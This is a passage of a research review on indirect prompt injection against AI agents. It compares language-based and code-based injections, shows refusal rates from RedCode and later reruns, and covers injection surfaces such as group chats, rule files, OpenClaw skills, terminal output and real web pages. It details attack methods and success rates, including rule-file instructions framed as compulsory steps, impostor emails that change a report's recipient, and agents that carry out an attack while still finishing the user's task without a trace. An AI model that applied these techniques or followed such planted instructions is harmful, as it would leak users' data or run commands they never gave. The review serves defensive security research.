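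But the two groups of attacks do not have the same goals. One category, which includes starring a project or subscribing to a post, exists only in the language form. Its overall success rate was 31.2%, about half that of the other two categories. Including it lowers the language average for reasons unrelated to form.

The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts and remove this category:

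| Model | Language, all goals | Language, goals that also exist as code | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3 | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 67.1 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 63.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 48.8 | 53.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.7 | 54.0 | 65.7 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 43.1 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.0 | 43.4 | 51.5 |
| Mean | 54.5 | 60.1 | 64.9 |

When the goals match, the average advantage of code shrinks to about 5 points. It disappears for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the three models on which the attacks worked most often. For the other four, it ranges from about 6 to 12 points. With 198 cases in each form, only GPT-5 mini's gap is clearly bigger than chance would usually produce.

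The remaining advantage may still be real, since the difference is in the same direction for all four of those models. But the two studies don't show that newer models have become more vulnerable to code, because they measured success differently and used different goals. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent showed an intention to carry it out, whereas Liao and colleagues required the harm to happen. A command to install a package may also blend in better than a command to delete a bank statement, because it closely resembles the installation task the user has set. II-Bench also doesn't report results for the two forms separately for each site, so the idea that the form has to suit the site remains untested on newer models.

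### Later models and later attacks

Liao and colleagues tested later Claude models only in a more realistic setting, where the agent starts at the beginning of the task and has to find the injected page on its own. They used 50 cases, chosen because they had succeeded most often in the earlier tests, and allowed the agent up to 50 steps. All 50 had succeeded against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it started on the injected page, but half succeeded when it started at the beginning of the task.

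| Claude model | Attacks that succeeded from the start of the task |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Opus 4 | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

These rates describe unusually effective attacks, so they are not comparable with the averages for all 864 cases. The attacks failed for different reasons across models. Sonnet 3.7 never reached the injection in 15 cases, and in another seven it tried to carry out the attack but could not finish. Opus 4.5 had only two and one such failures, because its greater skill at using a computer made it easier to exploit. Opus 4.6 always reached the page, but in 25 cases it recognised the injection in its reasoning and went on with the user's task, compared with three cases for Opus 4.5.

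A successful attack could also leave the user with no sign that anything was wrong. Liao and colleagues found that whenever an attack on Operator or Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in this setting, the agent also finished the user's task.

The end-to-end results are not reported separately for each form. Opus 4.6's improvement could come from recognising the attacker's persuasive sentences, which both forms share, in which case it should protect against both about equally. Or it could come from noticing harmful commands, in which case it might help more against code, where the command is visible before the agent acts.

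Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, adapted 65 RedTeamCUA cases for two recent models. Without a special defence, 46.2% of the attacks worked at least once in three runs against Qwen3.8-27B, and 38.5% worked in a single run against GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers used both sentences and commands but did not report separate results for each. Success rates varied widely by site. Injections in a shared OwnCloud document succeeded in 76% and 67% of cases against the two models, compared with 13% to 38% on Reddit and RocketChat. In the original 2025 study, RocketChat had been the most dangerous site.

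Before running RedTeamCUA, Seip and colleagues made its injections less conspicuous because well-aligned models had started to recognise the original wording as an attack. They also replaced web addresses that had led models to conclude that the sites were fake. Rerunning the original version on a current model might therefore measure how well the model recognises the test.

The strongest models did much better in a small trial of ten difficult attacks drawn from several collections. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two. Both successful attacks used an email from an address that resembled a colleague's, and the agent sent the impostor a confidential sales report. Neither needed a harmful command or a request for an extra action, because the user had already asked the agent to send the report and the attacker only had to change the recipient.

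Testing only fixed wording limits any comparison of the two forms, because an attacker can revise an injection that fails. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 browser tasks, first with fixed injections and then with up to 64 attempts in which the attacker could revise the text after each failure. The fixed injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. With revision, the rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, to 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and to between 78.8% and 95.4% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application, as RedTeamCUA's do, succeeded less often even with revision, at 7.9% against Sonnet 5 and 28.5% against GPT-5.5.

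RedTeamCUA and II-Bench each built their injections on a single template, so they compare one style of sentence with one style of command. Revising the text raised success against GPT-5.5 from below 1% to 65%, so a gap of 5 or 10 points between two fixed versions is weak evidence about which form would be more useful to a persistent attacker.

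## Whether agents refuse risky code more often than risky descriptions

RedTeamCUA compared forms of injection and found that none was consistently the most effective. Older research asks a similar question about user requests. In *RedCode* (2024), Guo, Liu and colleagues reported that agents refused a risky operation more often when the user supplied the code than when the user described the operation in words. The researchers acted as the user and asked the agent directly to carry out each operation, so the experiment contained no injections, although people sometimes cite its result as evidence about injection.

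### The RedCode execution test

The test covers 25 risk scenarios, such as deleting a system file, posting password files to a server or installing software from an untrusted source. For each scenario, the researchers wrote a Python program, had language models produce variants of it, and kept 30 that worked. GPT-4 then translated the programs for 20 scenarios into Bash, a language for shell commands. The other five had no workable Bash equivalent.

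GPT-4 also turned every program into two kinds of text. A summary states the task in a sentence or two, as a non-technical user might. A detailed description goes through the program step by step in words. With three formats for each program, the total is

$$(25 \times 30 + 20 \times 30) \times 3 = 4{,}050 \text{ cases}.$$

An agent given code had only to run it, while an agent given text had to write the program first. The researchers tested 19 agents, each a language model in one of three harnesses (ReAct, CodeAct and OpenCodeInterpreter). Only the ReAct agents attempted the Bash cases. Each agent worked in a sandbox, and a script checked whether it had refused the operation, failed to complete it, or succeeded.

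Guo, Liu and colleagues compared the formats most fully for GPT-4 in the ReAct harness. It refused text less often than code and completed the operation more often. Detailed descriptions succeeded more often than summaries, and GPT-4 refused Bash less often than Python in almost every format. An appendix gives exact rates for GPT-3.5 in the same harness, with 750 Python cases per format:

| What the user supplied | Refused (%) | Did not refuse, but failed (%) | Succeeded (%) |
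|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.1 | 1.6 | 79.3 |
| Code with a persuasive preface | 33.6 | 1.9 | 64.5 |
| Text summary | 10.0 | 20.9 | 69.1 |
| Detailed text description | 5.3 | 6.3 | 88.4 |

GPT-3.5 refused summaries about half as often as code, but summaries also succeeded less often because it accepted many of them and then wrote programs that didn't work. In one published example, it wrote a script to send a sensitive file to a server. The server rejected the malformed request, but the agent mistook this for success. When given the step-by-step version of the same task, it sent the file. So the finding that text succeeds more often than code holds for this agent only when the text is detailed enough to replace the code.

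The researchers suggest that text looks less risky because the agent has to interpret it before anything runs. On this account, the agent misses the danger in the description, then writes the dangerous program and runs it. They did not test this conjecture, but it is plausible for the ReAct agents, which wrote and ran a program in a single action and so had no separate chance to inspect it. A direct test would make the agent reread its program before running it. If the conjecture is right, refusals of text should then rise towards the rate for code.

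The researchers also tried adding five different safety instructions to GPT-3.5's system prompt. The strongest roughly doubled its refusal rates for plain code, summaries and detailed descriptions. Because the refusal rates for text started lower, the gap between code and text grew in percentage points. With that instruction, GPT-3.5 refused 35.9% of the code requests but only 10.9% of the detailed descriptions, and 83.2% of the detailed descriptions still succeeded.

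The explanation for Bash is also uncertain. The researchers suggest that Python may look more complex or risky to the models, or that the models are more familiar with Python and therefore more cautious with it. A simpler possibility is that translating a program into Bash can remove its most suspicious-looking part. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 refused a Python program that ran a system command through a construction familiar from attacks, but accepted the Bash version, which did the same thing with an ordinary command to list a folder.

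Nine of the 25 scenarios are closer to bad programming than to an attack, for example generating a key from a predictable number. Agents seldom refused these in any form. These scenarios count towards the averages, but few attackers would bother to inject them.

### Requests to write malware

A separate part of *RedCode* seems to contradict the execution test. It contains 160 requests to write malicious software, each in the form of an unfinished Python function. Each request includes the function's signature (its name and inputs) and a docstring, a plain-language note explaining what the function should do. GPT-4 refused 13.8% of these requests, GPT-4o 19.4% and DeepSeek-Coder 11.3%, but Claude Opus refused almost all, GPT-3.5 87.5% and Llama-2-7B 61.9%. When the researchers let the models test and revise their code, GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell to 30.6%, while Claude Opus still refused 96.9%.

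Earlier benchmarks had asked for malware in plain language, and models usually refused. Models refused the code-like requests in this test less often, whereas in the execution test they refused the code-like form more often. Guo, Liu and colleagues think safety training covered code-like formats less well, and that the detail in each docstring also made models more likely to comply.

The comparison with earlier benchmarks is loose, however, because the requests were different. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) review 13 collections of malicious-code requests, including RedCode, and warn that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable. The collections differ in the malware requested, the phrasing of the requests and the scoring of the answers.

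RMCBench, one of the 13, compares text-based and code-based requests within a single collection. Young and Moody report that the 11 models tested on it refused 40.4% of requests that described the malware in text and 11.5% of those that gave the model code to work from. This agrees with RedCode's malware result.

Another experiment gives no sign that agents refuse unfinished functions less often than text requests. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), by Guo, Xie and colleagues, presents an automated attacker that revises requests until a code agent carries them out. As a baseline, the researchers sent two agents RedCode's unfinished functions and RMCBench's text requests without revision. The ReAct agent refused 34.4% of the functions and 33.5% of the text requests, while OpenCodeInterpreter refused 90.0% and 81.3%. However, the two collections again ask for different malware, and the researchers scored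 them differently.

### A 2026 rerun with the opposite result

Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, reran RedCode's execution test on newer models. Their main interest was a method for getting past refusals, but they first recorded what each agent did with the plain request, in code and in text:

| Harness and model | Refused code (%) | Refused text (%) | Code succeeded (%) | Text succeeded (%) |
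|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 38.3 | 56.0 | 60.4 | 37.9 |
| ReAct, GPT-4.1 | 20.1 | 49.5 | 75.6 | 45.7 |
| ReAct, GPT-5.1 | 12.0 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 11.8 |
| ReAct, DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 | 44.7 | 73.9 | 51.2 |
| ReAct, DeepSeek-Coder | 58.5 | 13.2 | 34.4 | 60.7 |
| CodeAct, GPT-4o | 48.3 | 81.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| CodeAct, GPT-4.1 | 57.7 | 89.3 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| CodeAct, GPT-5.1 | 29.7 | 48.7 | 59.1 | 24.1 |
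| CodeAct, DeepSeek-V3 | 10.5 | 44.6 | 76.4 | 38.1 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 46.5 | 47.7 | 14.3 | 17.5 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeLlama 7B | 32.1 | 44.8 | 5.7 | 22.6 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, CodeLlama 13B | 35.6 | 21.5 | 12.7 | 15.9 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.1 | 17.2 | 13.7 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 33.7 | 69.8 | 61.4 |
| Mean | 32.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 34.1 |

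Agents refused requests written as text more often than requests written as code in 11 of the 14 set-ups, the reverse of the 2024 result. Code also succeeded more often in nine of them. Agents accepted but failed to complete about the same share of requests in both forms (19% for code and 18% for text), so the difference in average success comes from refusals.

Two success rates appear to be mislabelled as refusal rates in the paper's prose. It reports average refusal rates of 44.36% for code and 28.02% for text, which would suggest the opposite and agree with RedCode. Those figures are the average success rates in the paper's own table, excluding Codex and Claude Code.

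The gap between text and code refusals depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.1 refused text more often than code by 74 percentage points in ReAct and 19 in CodeAct, but slightly less often in Codex. The Codex and Claude Code rows are less certain than the others because some of their percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 cases. Still, the gap changed so much with the same model that it can't be a fixed property of how the model reads code and text.

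Ge and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. The detailed 2024 figures come from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which were not in the rerun, so the two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other. One older model, DeepSeek-Coder in ReAct, still shows the 2024 pattern strongly. The newest models in the rerun, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now several releases old, so it is still unknown whether the latest models refuse risky code or risky descriptions more often.

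### Does the form expose the harm?

These results might be compatible if agents refuse when they can recognize a harmful purpose, and the form of a request matters only because it exposes or hides that purpose. A command that deletes a password file shows the danger at once, while a description of the same step may sound like maintenance. For other tasks, a description could state a harm that takes some effort to find in the code.

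Several experiments support this idea by changing the visible clues while keeping the task the same. In RedCode's harmful-website scenario, the web addresses contained words like "dangerous". When Guo, Liu and colleagues replaced those words with random characters and left the pages unchanged, an OpenCodeInterpreter agent's refusal rate fell from 23% to 0.8%. The persuasive preface in the GPT-3.5 results was meant to talk the agent into running the code, but refusals rose from 19.1% to 33.6%, perhaps because the agent recognised an attempt at persuasion.

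CIRCLE, another collection in Young and Moody's review, contains requests for agents to run programs that use up a computer's processor, memory or disk. Each request has an openly malicious version and an innocent-sounding one, which models refused much less often.

*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found a similar effect in cases involving a legal duty to preserve documents. The agents read either an explicit warning about the risk or a plain statement of the same facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro always held back after the warning and never after the plain statement. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time after the warning and 48% after the plain statement, and Gemini 3 Flash 43% and 14%. With only seven cases, chance could explain the differences for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

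The malware requests are harder to explain this way, because many of them don't hide their purpose. In one published example, the function's name includes the word "adware" and the docstring calls the program an attack. GPT-4 nonetheless refused only about one such request in seven. A model may treat an unfinished function as a programming exercise, whatever its purpose.

That suggests instead that agents refuse requests resembling those they learned to refuse in training. Models from 2024 had perhaps seen many chat requests for malware and few unfinished functions, and later models may have learned to refuse plain descriptions of risky operations as well. This would explain why some models refuse code more often and others refuse text more often, but it is speculative because none of these studies examined the models' training data.

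To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would need four versions of each request, two in code and two in text, with the harmful purpose named in only one of each pair. If refusals depend on how visible the harmful purpose is, naming it should raise them equally in both forms. If they depend on how closely the request resembles training data, the effect of naming the purpose should depend on the form and differ between models.

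### Refusing a request and resisting an injection

To refuse its user's request, an agent has to judge it too harmful, but to resist an injection, it has to avoid following an instruction that its user never gave, even one that is harmless in itself. An agent that looks only for harmful actions has no reason to stop when an outsider has merely changed who receives a report, as in the attacks that fooled Claude Sonnet 5. An agent that never refused its user anything could still resist every injection if it took instructions from nobody else.

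In an experiment closer to injection, Guo, Xie and colleagues placed RedCode's text requests after an ordinary programming question, joined by wording typical of prompt injection, and sent the result to OpenCodeInterpreter. Refusals fell from 18.5% to 13.5%, but the success rate barely changed, from 54.4% to 53.3%, because the agent accepted more requests and then failed to carry them out.

A lower refusal rate does not always bring a higher attack success rate, because an attack on a code agent needs a working program as well as the agent's compliance. Ge and colleagues also saw this with GPT-4o in ReAct. When they presented risky code as part of a routine software test, without revising it after failures, refusals fell from 38.3% to 7.6%, but success rose by less than one percentage point.

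The experiment in RedCodeAgent doesn't measure resistance to indirect injection, because the whole text arrived in the user's own message. The agent had no outside source to distrust, and it might reasonably have treated the change of subject as the user's own.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents against both direct malicious requests and planted attacks, using simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. When the researchers typed in malicious goals as plain requests, almost all the agents refused, and the success rate was close to zero. When a third party planted the attack in content, tools or skills that the agent used for a legitimate task, success ranged from 17.7% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% for Google's agent software with Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap arose because the researchers had refined the planted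 attacks against another agent and kept ones that worked. Even so, a near-perfect record of refusing plain requests is poor evidence that an agent is safe against injection.

The researchers also refined attacks for a malicious user to send directly, and these succeeded between 26.9% and 59.6% of the time. Agents more vulnerable to these attacks were mostly more vulnerable to injection too. The clearest exception was the Gemini agent, which did worst of the eight against injection but ranked fourth for direct misuse.

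Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often took the harmful action and then refused, probably because the model could request several tool calls at once without considering each one. A test that scored only the final message would count these cases as refusals.

An injection can also fail without the agent recognising it. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes "principled rejection", where the agent refuses the instruction because of its safety training, from "incidental bypass", where the agent passes over the instruction because it is so far from the current task. Both count as failed injections in the success rate. Incidental bypass may be more common, since *INFUSE* (2026) found that explicit refusal was rare across 19 models. It is also the weaker protection, because an attacker can write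 an instruction that fits the task.

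## Where the instruction arrives: chats, documents, rule files and repositories

An attacker who can fit an instruction to the agent's task can often choose where the agent will read it. The location matters because agents are supposed to follow instructions in some of the text they read. Developers write rule files for coding assistants to follow, and a user may ask an agent to work through a to-do list. A web page that the agent is only summarising has no such authority. The harness also affects trust, because it labels each piece of text before the model reads it.

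### One set of goals on seven surfaces

Zhao and colleagues ran the LivePI attacks against OpenClaw on a cloud machine connected to live email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that the researchers controlled. They tried the same 169 cases with five models. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
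|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email | 50 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Local document | 50 | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Repository links | 4 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases, since email, the local document and the tutorial account for 150 of the 169 cases. On those three surfaces, one attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 (0.7%) and 31 succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro (20.7%). If each row of the table had equal weight, the rates would be 30.4% for Opus and 52.4% for Gemini.

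Every group-chat attack worked against every model, which suggests that the harness is at least partly the cause. Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code and found that it added group messages to the prompt with the role "user", the same role it gave the owner's messages. It labelled emails, files and web pages as tool results. By default, anyone in the group could address the agent, and the attacks worked even from an account that had never paired with OpenClaw and could not message it privately. OpenClaw separately reserves some tools for the owner, but this did not prevent a stranger's message from steering the model.

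Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage can override its role label. In the group chats, the style and the label matched, because the message was a direct request to the agent and OpenClaw marked it as the user's. A more cautious model might refuse a request that looked harmful in itself, but it could not detect that the request came from the wrong person, so a better model alone is unlikely to solve this problem.

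The table still doesn't show how much of the gap between chat and email is due to the label, because the attacks also differed in other ways. The chat attacks stated the goal plainly and needed no prior request from the owner, while the emails and documents used ten deceptive templates that the researchers had chosen from 77 after pilot runs. An experimenter could isolate the label's effect by sending the same message twice and changing only its role label. Zhao and colleagues describe the label as one main cause, which seems about right.

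The local document, email and tutorial all had the tool-result label, but their attack success rates differed too. The user's request may explain part of this. In the document cases, the user told the agent to complete the items on a to-do list in order, and the injected text was the last item. In the tutorial cases, the user asked the agent to follow the setup steps, but in the published example the injected text comes after the tutorial's closing line, so it is further from what the user asked for. Results also differed greatly between models. On the same document, 25 of 50 attacks succeeded against GLM-5 and none succeeded against Opus 4.6.

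The repository row measures a different kind of attack, code-carried execution. It has only four cases, so even if all four attacks succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as about 40%. Zhao and colleagues treat the result as a warning about severity, not an estimate of how often such attacks work. The result also doesn't show whether agents trust text in repositories more than text in emails, since no repository case relied on a written instruction.

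GPT-5.3 judged the runs, and the researchers checked for effects such as sent emails and changed settings. The judge's instructions counted concrete steps towards an unsafe action as a successful attack, so some attacks counted as successes may not have been completed. The researchers also did not report repeating any runs. These problems could change the lower success rates by several percentage points, but they could hardly explain the difference between 100% in chats and 2% in email for Opus 4.6.

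### Files that are meant to give orders

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested injections in rule files on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding editors with built-in agents. The study paired each of five public rule files with a public software project. The projects included a TypeScript search tool, a C++ program and a browser extension.

Liu and colleagues made 314 attacks from an open-source library of security tests, each pairing a command with a description of what it does. The attacks covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers removed openly hostile words from the descriptions, then placed one description at a time in a rule file. They used the matching command only for scoring. The user asked the editor to refactor the project, which means reorganising its code without changing what it does.

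These are language-based injections that result in code. The attacker described a task, such as compressing a folder, and the model wrote the shell command. Some descriptions also named the program to use.

In Cursor's Auto mode, which picks the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The rate on the TypeScript project was 83.4%. Success rates depended on the editor as well as the model. On the same project, Claude 4 Sonnet ran the attacker's action in 69.1% of cases in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 41.1% in Copilot, and the paper gives two different figures for Cursor, 73.9% and 76.8%.

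Success also varied with the attacker's aim. Across the five projects, Auto mode carried out 91.1% of attacks that gathered information about the computer and 55.6% of those that sent data out. Gathering information often uses the same commands as ordinary programming work, so these attacks may have stood out less.

A program scored the attacks by comparing the commands the editor ran with the expected one, and counted a partial match as a success. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found the scoring 99.1% accurate. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full. Both editors were set to run commands without asking, as many developers do, so the rates apply to an agent that nobody is checking. The models date from the first half of 2025.

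Liu and colleagues tested 20 of the attacks with different user requests, including some that did not mention the rule file. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded each time, because the editor found and read the rules on its own. The researchers then varied the wording around the injected description. When the wording presented the action as a compulsory step, 15 to 19 attacks worked, but without that wording at most one did.

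The assistant read the instruction whatever the user had asked for, but acted on it only when it sounded like a requirement of the project, so putting it in the rule file was not enough to make the assistant obey. Liu and colleagues did not test the same text in an ordinary document, so their high rates don't show how much the rule file itself added.

They also tested rule files that ask the agent to write the attacker's action into one of the project's programs. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the resulting program contained the action. The written instruction has then become code that can do harm without the model when the developer later runs the project as usual.

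OpenClaw handles skills similarly. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), the harness puts a skill's instruction file into the model's context and treats it as placed and endorsed by the operator. The installation process doesn't verify that the skill's content is intact, and no sandbox separates a loaded skill from the software that runs commands.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) compares written instructions with executable scripts inside OpenClaw skills. It separates getting the malicious content into the agent from the harm that follows. The content always got in, because the user installed the skill. Malicious scripts then worked almost every time on most of the four models, because the agents did not inspect them, and 77.1% of the time on GPT-5.4. Written instructions were less reliable and worked only 3.3% of the time on Anthropic's Opus model.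 Both attacks arrived in a skill, so for Opus most of the difference must come from the content and what interpreted it.

The same experiments included attacks on OpenClaw's identity files, which hold the agent's own rules and values. Here the attacker first has to get the agent to edit the files:

| Model | Agent accepted the edit (%) | Agent later acted on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 89.2 | 93.1 |
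| Gemini | 85.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2 | 76.2 |
| Opus | 65.4 | 60.8 |

GPT-5.4 accepted the edit most often but was less likely than Sonnet or Gemini to act on it. Agents did not always follow instructions, even those in their own rules.

### Instructions met in the middle of a long task

Rule files and skills usually reach the model near the start of a job. An agent working from a command line also reads text from many other sources as it works, such as error messages, logs and the output of programs it has just run. *INFUSE* covers these sources with 40 tasks, including debugging, organising files and deploying software, and 56 attacks. The attacks fall into five groups: stealing data, altering data, gaining privileges, disabling safeguards or damaging the system, and introducing malicious software components.

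The researchers planted each attack in a file name, a file's contents, a configuration file, terminal output or an archive. Some of the text was in place before the agent started, and some appeared only when the agent ran a program. In the main tests, all 19 models used the same simple harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, which lets a model run one shell command at a time inside an isolated container. These tests produced 26,220 attack runs with no added defence.

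On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded according to a language model that read the run records, and 15.4% according to a program that looked for concrete evidence such as a changed file. The rates based on the language model's judgments ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Sonnet's rate is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, probably missed some successful attacks. In a sample that people also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they thought the agent had complied. That sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so this error rate does not apply directly to the whole benchmark.

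*INFUSE* records the surface of every injection, but it reports success by model, task and type of harm, not by surface. The differences between tasks are indirect evidence about the effect of the surface. Attacks succeeded in 51.6% of runs on a technical-writing task and 4.6% on an image-processing task. In all five high-success tasks that the researchers examined closely, the user told the agent to read existing material, and the agent explored the project before acting. An instruction in that material could pass for part of the assignment. But the researchers picked these tasks because attacks had succeeded there, and did not examine a matching group of safer tasks.

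GPT-5's behaviour fits this explanation. It often treated injected instructions as prerequisites for the user's task and carried out both. Attacks against it succeeded 26.3% of the time, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

No model explicitly refused more than 1.0% of the time, and those refusals were seldom what a user would want. An earlier count found 100 refusals in 37,836 runs, and in 98 of those refusals the agent failed to finish the user's task. Some agents stopped because they believed a planted business rule or a false error message, which could be what an attacker wanted.

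### The same attack in another harness

An attack that works in one harness may fail in another. *INFUSE* tests this by taking attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent and repeating them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task:

| Harness | Model | Attacks repeated | Succeeded again (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 28.0 |
| Claude Code | GPT-4o-mini | 122 | 18.9 |
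| Claude Code | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 98 | 35.7 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4o-mini | 118 | 21.2 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5 Nano | 43 | 9.3 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 50 | 16.0 |

Altogether, 102 of the 456 attacks (22.4%) succeeded again. Neither commercial harness was clearly safer. Of 90 attacks tested on GPT-4o-mini in both, 22.2% succeeded in Claude Code and 17.8% in Codex, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

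This does not mean that the commercial harnesses stopped 78% of attacks. The researchers repeated only attacks that had already worked once, and some of those might have failed on a second try even in the original harness. Some of the attacks that had failed there might also have worked in Claude Code or Codex. The result does show that an attack's success rate depends on the combination of model and harness, as the Cursor and Copilot results also suggest.

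### Injections on real web pages

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the attacks themselves. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that other people had already placed on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as calls to disregard earlier instructions. They found more examples through two search services for internet-connected machines. After reviewing the matches, they had 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

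Injections were still rare, appearing on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the main web archive, or about one in 87,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search would miss injections with unusual wording and those in most languages other than English.

Most of the text was meant for machines, and about 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. About half of the text was in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display. Other injections were in comments, metadata or page elements that the site had hidden.

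Many site owners apparently used injections defensively. Khodayari and colleagues classified 4,093 injections as attempts to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse, and 3,096 as attempts to expose automated visitors. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Only 13 were meant to extract secret information, and 157 were meant to make a system run something harmful, such as a command to delete a database. Some injections belong to more than one group.

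The small number of commands does not establish that code-based injection is rare outside laboratories, because the search covered only the language of prompt injection. It would have missed malicious packages, as well as any harmful command in an installation guide that appeared without such language.

To see whether the injections worked, the researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them. They gave each model every page in four representations, for a total of 5,200 runs:

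| What the model received | Followed the injection (%) | Run failed with an error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's markup removed | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1 | 20.3 |
| A structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| The raw response, including headers | 0.2 | 25.8 |

Khodayari and colleagues think markup helps a model notice that an instruction is hidden or separate from the article. If they are right, a harness that removes markup before the model reads the page can make an injection more convincing, because the instruction then looks like any other sentence.

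Errors complicate the comparison because HTML and raw responses were often too long for the smaller models to process, so those models could not follow the injection. Excluding the failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses. This correction is incomplete because the models that failed were often the ones most likely to obey. Snapshots caused few errors, so they are the better comparison with plain text. But a snapshot may omit some hidden text, which could also explain the difference.

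These figures also describe models that only wrote summaries and had no tools. Most of the injections were crude and not written for the task. The low rates are therefore poor evidence about an agent that has shell access and is following a page's instructions. In six runs, however, the model pointed out the injection and still obeyed it, so recognising an attack is not always enough to resist it.

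### What the model records about a source

If surfaces differ so much in their effect, a model might have no general sense of which text is an instruction and which is data. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Readable Before Actionable* by reading and changing the internal activations of small open models. They use "channel" to mean the source or setting of the text, such as a tool's output, a simulated Slack workspace or the agent's stored memory, which is close to the meaning of "surface" here.

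The researchers first gave each of two models 1,440 short prompts. Each prompt contained a command that the user wanted the model either to carry out or to treat as text to summarise. Some commands were in quotation marks. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the command was to be carried out or summarised. In the hardest test, they reversed the relation between the command's role and the quotation marks after training, so that a classifier relying on the punctuation would fail.

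The researchers scored the classifier by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. In a separate test with 120 examples from three sources, the researchers removed the part of the activations that identified the source, and the score fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. These models evidently represent the difference between instructions and data, not just the format or source of the text.

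The next experiments tested whether changing the activations would stop attacks. At a chosen layer and token, the model's state is a list of numbers, $h$. The researchers estimated a direction $d$ from examples and changed the state as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda \max(0, \langle h, d\rangle - \mu)\,d.$$

Here $\langle h, d\rangle$ measures how far the state lies along the direction, $\mu$ is the average for harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. The edit pushes the state back if $\langle h, d\rangle$ is above $\mu$ and otherwise does nothing.

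The direction that separated instructions from data in the short prompts did little to stop attacks in simulated Slack tasks. With Qwen, it lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%. A direction estimated from other Slack runs, by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, lowered the rate to 21.2%. So a signal that a classifier can detect may not help an engineer change the model's behaviour.

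Directions also transferred poorly between sources. A direction estimated from tool outputs cut the success rate of tool-output attacks from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on attacks through Slack and memory. The Slack direction cut the success rate of Slack attacks from 33.3% to 21.8%, and the memory direction cut that of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5%, but both were much less effective against attacks from other sources.

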